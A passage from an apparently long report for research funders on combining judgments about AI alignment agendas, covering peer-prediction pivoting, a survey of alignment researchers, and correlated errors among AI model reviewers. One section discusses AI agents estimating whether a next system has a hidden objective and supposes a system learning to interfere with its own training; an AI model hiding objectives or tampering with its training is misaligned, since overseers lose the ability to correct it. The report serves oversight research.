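Palley and Soll's full formula multiplies the weight reviewers give to their own evidence by the fraction of reviewers who have any, then divides the gap between the mean rating and the mean prediction by the result. Neither the weight nor the fraction can exceed 1, so in this model the right adjustment is always at least as large as the minimal pivot.

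Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes doubling the adjustment, which would give 50 in the example. In the same model, this is the largest fixed multiple that never makes a very large panel less accurate, on average, than taking the mean. Rilling compared the methods on twelve existing datasets, five of which are shown here:

| What people estimated | Reduction in error, minimal pivot | Reduction in error, doubled pivot |
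|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 9% |
| Grocery prices | 7% | 13% |
| Bias of a coin, each person with private evidence | 29% | 30% |
| Bias of a coin, all the better-informed people with the same extra evidence | 8% | 8% |
| Winners of early-round college basketball games | 1% | 1% |

Both versions had a lower error than the mean on all twelve datasets. The two coin experiments show why the source of the extra evidence matters. If the better-informed people all have the same extra evidence, adding more of them can't average out its flaws. Alignment reviewers who had all seen the same unpublished result would have this problem.

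Every panel in these datasets had at least 46 people, so the results may not apply to a panel of twelve. Rilling resampled the data to simulate smaller groups and found that the doubled pivot performed poorly with about five people. Both versions of the pivot magnify accidental errors. If one of twelve reviewers misreads the scale and gives a rating 24 points too low, the mean falls by 2 points, the minimal pivot by 4 and the doubled pivot by 6.

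Palley and Soll also found that people's estimates and predictions drifted toward 50, probably because some of them expected coins to be fair. Minimal pivoting therefore helped most with nearly fair coins, and less with coins that almost always landed the same way. It might likewise help a funder less with agendas that are very likely to fail.

*Peer-prediction weighting* uses the predictions to decide how much each person's estimate should count. Palley and Satopää (2023) developed one version in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*. It had a lower error than the minimal pivot on eleven of Rilling's twelve datasets. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* explores using predictions to find the most expert people. Someone who expects to disagree with everyone else may know both the common view and something that others have missed. But they may also be a contrarian, so the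 funder should read their reasons before giving them extra weight.

### A survey that asked alignment researchers to predict one another

In spring 2024, AE Studio, an organisation with its own alignment agenda, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", first giving their own views and then what they thought the alignment community as a whole believed.

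Respondents accurately predicted how popular different research directions were. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what AI models can do and how they behave). Methods for adjusting current models came next, followed by plans to have AI solve alignment. Theoretical work, including provably safe designs and corrigibility, came last.

They were much worse at predicting views about timelines. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) within five years, but they thought other alignment researchers did. They also wrongly expected the community to see progress in AI capabilities and work on alignment as incompatible.

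*Why an accurate prediction doesn't prove the ranking right*

When people predict the average rating correctly, pivoting leaves it unchanged. If respondents rate interpretability at 4 out of 5 and predict a 4, the adjusted rating is still 4. This could happen for several reasons:

| Why ratings match predictions | How much the agreement is worth |
|---|---|
| Everyone relies entirely on the same evidence | No more than that evidence |
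| Everyone has separate evidence and expects others to have found the same | Close to that of independent opinions |
| People's own evidence happens to support the shared evidence | More than the shared evidence alone |
| People already know one another's opinions | Impossible to tell from the predictions |

The first and last explanations are both plausible for alignment researchers, who can see which directions attract posts, jobs and grants. Nineteenth-century physicists could probably have predicted that most of their colleagues believed in the aether, but the belief was wrong. Berg and colleagues warn against concluding from the ranking that everyone should give up theory and work on interpretability. They have a stake in this, since they expect the neglected approaches AE Studio favours to count mostly as theory. But their respondents also doubted that current research was on track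 or covered enough of the plausible approaches.

*What the mistake about timelines could mean*

Fewer people expected AGI within five years than respondents had predicted, so the surprisingly popular answer was that it would take longer. Nobody can check that answer until 2029, and many respondents may have changed their minds since 2024. The gap may also have a cause unrelated to when AGI will arrive. For example, people who expect it soon may write about it more, which would make their view seem more common than it is.

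The other explanation is that the sample may not have represented the community. Berg and colleagues recruited almost all participants through a post on LessWrong. Most of the researchers were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for at least two years. Berg and colleagues asked them to predict the views of the whole community but compared their predictions with the answers of this group, so they could have been right about the community and still have appeared wrong.

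*Newer surveys*

CaML's 2026 polls, described in its *What is the alignment community thinking*, asked people only for their own views. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience and asked them to predict their peers' answers on when such systems would first exist and how many members of the public would believe in them.

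Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Peer predictions wouldn't correct for that, because like-minded participants could predict one another's answers perfectly. A funder who surveys alignment researchers should therefore recruit from several groups. The funder should also ask participants to predict the answers of the other participants, since those answers will be known: "What percentage of the others taking this survey will say that the agenda will pass its test?"

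## Decide what agreement between AI models adds

A funder could have twelve AI models review an agenda in an afternoon. If their errors were as correlated as researchers have found on other tasks, their agreement would provide only as much evidence as one or two independent reviewers. Most models have also done no better than chance at judging AI safety proposals, and agreement among such models is no evidence that an agenda is good.

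### Why models review research

AI systems can now write research proposals faster than people can read them. For *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote more than 90,000. Experiments could test the proposals, but *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) points out that experiments are expensive and that their results also depend on how well someone carries out the idea. Developers therefore have other models score the proposals, and sometimes use the scores for training. A funder with 800 applications might use models to score them for the same reason.

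Running one model many times does not produce many independent reviewers, because every run uses the same trained model. Repetition removes only the random variation between runs. If that variation makes up a fifth of the variance of the model's errors, any two runs have an error correlation of 0.8, and twenty runs are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent reviewers.

### Different models give the same wrong answers

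Using models from several companies helps less than we might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Accurate models often agree because they are right, so Kim and colleagues looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
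|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures assume that a model picks at random among the wrong options. If one wrong option is more plausible than the others, even models with nothing in common will agree more often than the chance rate. This is still a problem for a funder, because adding more models won't correct a mistake they all tend to make.

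More accurate models had more similar errors. Kim and colleagues estimate that on Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This would rise to about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company would add only two percentage points. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the link between accuracy and similar errors, since questions with a wrong key make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent mistakes.

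Shared errors also distort the scores that models give one another. Suppose a model acting as judge can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and it marks another model's answers by comparing them with its own. The other model gets 60 right. If it also misses all 20 questions that the judge misses, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of them, the judge will mark 72 of its answers correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

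Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are with the formula

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For two equally accurate reviewers answering yes-or-no questions, the result equals ρ.

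Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. A funder should therefore avoid having a model review a proposal that it or a similar model helped write.

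### Nine models worth about two reviewers

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated the effective number for nine models from seven companies. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. Across 1,000 pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth

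9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent models.

With that correlation, no number of models could be worth more than about 2.6.

The majority verdict of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that a majority of nine independent models with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

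Rewording the prompt or making the answers more random barely changed the effective number. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Keeping only the best model from each company lowered it to 1.93, partly because this left fewer models and partly because the best ones tended to fail on the same items.

Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people on this and two similar tests. This comparison favours people, because the right answer was whatever most of the 100 people said, so a mistake that most of them shared would be scored as correct.

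Suppose nine models, each right about alignment agendas 65% of the time, all recommend one that started at a 30% probability. Treating the models as independent would raise that probability to 99%. Using Kohli's correlation would raise it only to about 62%. Errors about research may be more or less correlated than errors about pairs of sentences, but either way, a funder should not be reassured by the label "independent". *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes scores from "two independent LLM judges". If Kohli's correlation applied, the two would count as only 1.4 independent judges.

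### Forecasts of real events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found even higher correlations between models' forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Leaving out questions whose answers had probably leaked into the models' training data barely changed the average of 0.77.

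By the usual formula, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the formula's upper limit no matter how many such models are added.

These correlations overstate how much bias the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 0 or 1, so an event that nobody could have foreseen gives every forecaster a similar error. Two forecasters who know nothing might both answer close to 50% every time, with independent random variation of about 10 points. If half the questions turn out "yes", their errors would have a correlation of 0.96. Averaging the three models would still do little to reduce their error, whatever the reason for the correlation.

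Spiro cites earlier research in which correlations between human forecasters' errors were typically 0.1 to 0.3. The combined forecasts of Metaculus users were more accurate than any model's, with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model.

Spiro then looked for signs that people were adopting the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, human forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but this was mostly because both were closer to the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so the models may still have had some influence.

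Before ChatGPT, people and models overestimated the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Spiro concludes that the models learned human biases from their training data. Five topics are too few to establish this, but a funder should take the possibility seriously. A model trained on alignment researchers' papers and forum posts may have learned their shared biases too.

### How models did on AI safety proposals

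In August 2026, Baig and colleagues reported how well 19 models predicted the researchers' choices in *TASTE*. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of the 92 choices. The other 18 were all close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match 77%.

Even Fable 5's 60% could be luck. If all 19 models had guessed, we would expect the luckiest to score between 57% and 60%, depending on how much its guesses changed between the two versions of the prompt. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

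Baig and colleagues found two biases that a funder could partly correct:

- *Order.* Swapping the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. The funder can ask in both orders and average the answers.
- *The question in the prompt.* Models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the research question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared one, which amounts to about three pairs.

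The second bias seems to have lowered Fable 5's accuracy as well. Baig and colleagues report that it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18. If a funder gives a model the text of a funding call, the model might likewise judge how closely each proposal follows the call.

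Readers on LessWrong questioned the comparison between models and researchers. One pointed out that the researchers had discussed their ratings and the models had not. Baig and colleagues agreed that a fairer conclusion would be that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their ratings. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought both people and models would do better with more time and resources.

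### Matching experts can mean sharing their bias

Models do better on some other research tasks. Zhong and colleagues use a model to decide whether two summaries describe the same problem or approach, and checked its answers against people's. That task is easier than judging whether an approach will work, and they call model judges' verdicts on research ideas "not yet reliable". They cite studies in which model judges disagreed with experts about novelty or rated unsound ideas as sound, though they note that human reviewers are inconsistent too. The most encouraging result is still from Wen and colleagues, whose specially trained model predicted experimental results better than a majority of five experts.

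A model's scores can also reflect its similarity to the system it is judging. In *IdeaScientist*, the same Qwen model scored all the proposals and powered the system that beat rivals based on Claude and GPT. Liu, Tao and colleagues say they validated their measures with other evaluations and human annotation, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the scores may have been biased towards the Qwen-based system.

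A model that matched experts as well as they match one another could have learned what makes research succeed, or what experts like. To see the difference, suppose an expert's score is the sum of truth, shared bias and noise, with variances of 1, 1 and 4, as in an earlier example.

| Who gives the score | Correlation with an expert's score | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.33 | 0.41 |
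| A model that has learned only the truth | 0.41 | 1 |
| A model that has learned only the shared bias | 0.41 | 0 |
| A model that has learned both equally | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The model whose scores reflect only the experts' bias agrees with the experts exactly as well as the model whose scores reflect only the truth. Both agree with an expert better than another expert does, because the models' scores contain no noise. The model that reflects both bias and truth agrees best, so a funder who chose models by their agreement with experts would choose one that reproduces the experts' mistakes.

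Something like this happened in *TASTE*. Some models scored higher when Baig and colleagues showed them examples of the researchers' past choices. But the models' explanations often relied on which techniques particular researchers preferred. Knowing a researcher's preference would help a model predict their choice even if the preference were mistaken.

Comparing models with a whole field has the same weakness. Zhong and colleagues scored AI-written proposals by how closely they resembled papers that researchers published the following year. The proposals reached only 18% of the human level for ideas, but an unusual proposal might be one that the field had wrongly ignored. To check, they had experts review the work without knowing who or what had written it. Proposals that resembled no human paper got the worst reviews, which suggests they were weaker, unless the experts shared the field's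 blind spots.

### Adding up research by AI agents

Correlated errors could do more damage if AI agents carry out alignment research as well as review it. Bowkis and colleagues imagine each generation of AI agents helping to estimate the probability that the next generation has no hidden objective. That estimate could be far too confident if someone combines the agents' papers as though they were independent, even if each paper is accurate about its own uncertainty.

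Their example of ten papers that all assume the same theory shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the new system has a hidden objective, and each paper has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and 40% if it isn't. Ten independent favourable papers would have a likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaving about a 0.1% chance of a hidden objective. Now suppose the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case each paper has an 80% chance of a favourable result whether or not the system is safe. The ratio falls to about 10, and the chance of a hidden objective rises to about 9%. A hundred more favourable papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce that chance.

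Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI agents. The agents share training data and sometimes the same trained model, and they can produce far more papers than people can compare. Training them to win human approval also removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

Past results may not reveal the risk that papers will fail together. If a new system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time, even if the papers' earlier errors had been unrelated.

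There are several possible replies:

- *Rely on fewer papers.* A single decisive experiment would leave nothing to add up. But if an agent picks the key papers from a large collection, the funder has to trust its choice.
- *Map the links.* Safety engineers can draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. This works only for the links they know about.
- *Break the problem into parts.* Debate and similar methods let people judge smaller claims. Bowkis and colleagues answer that these methods have no good way to recombine uncertain claims whose errors are related.
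- *Test the agents.* Models can answer thousands of questions with known answers, so researchers can measure their shared errors far more precisely than those of human experts. Bowkis and colleagues propose such tests, including ones on completed research that the models have not seen.

The last reply seems strongest to us for ordinary research, where results arrive soon enough to check. It is weaker for the safety of a much more capable system, because tests can't include the situation that matters most. Experiments can also replace some opinions, as they did for the training methods that AI agents proposed in Chen and colleagues' study.

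### When to add a model to a human panel

A model's verdict is worth including if the model has predicted similar results better than chance and its errors differ from the human reviewers' errors. The funder can check both with seed questions whose answers appeared after the model's training data ended. In Kohli's tests, the effective number of models stabilized after about 200 questions. Human reviewers will answer far fewer, so the funder should estimate one average correlation between the model and the whole panel.

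That correlation determines how much the model can add. Suppose a model is as accurate as each of the twelve reviewers, who together are equivalent to 3.33 independent reviewers. The table shows the panel's effective number of independent reviewers, using the best weights, after adding either one model or nine models with Kohli's correlation of 0.391.

| Correlation between each model and each reviewer | Add one model | Add nine models |
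|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.79 | 4.38 |
| 0.2 | 3.46 | 3.67 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the models add nothing, even though they are as accurate as the reviewers. Giving each of the nine models a full vote would then reduce the panel's worth to about 3.0, because they would have nine of the 21 votes. The funder should treat all the models as one group and give it no more weight than a human group.

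The funder should collect the models' verdicts separately and keep them from the reviewers until the reviewers have given their private first answers. It should also ask reviewers whether they used a model. If eight of the twelve asked the same model for an assessment, its errors may already be reflected in the vote, and adding its verdict would count those errors again.

A model without a good record can still help by finding things that people can check, such as an experiment that a proposal misreports or an earlier paper that it overlooks. A reviewer can look at the source and correct the mistake, so the funder doesn't have to decide how much to trust the model.
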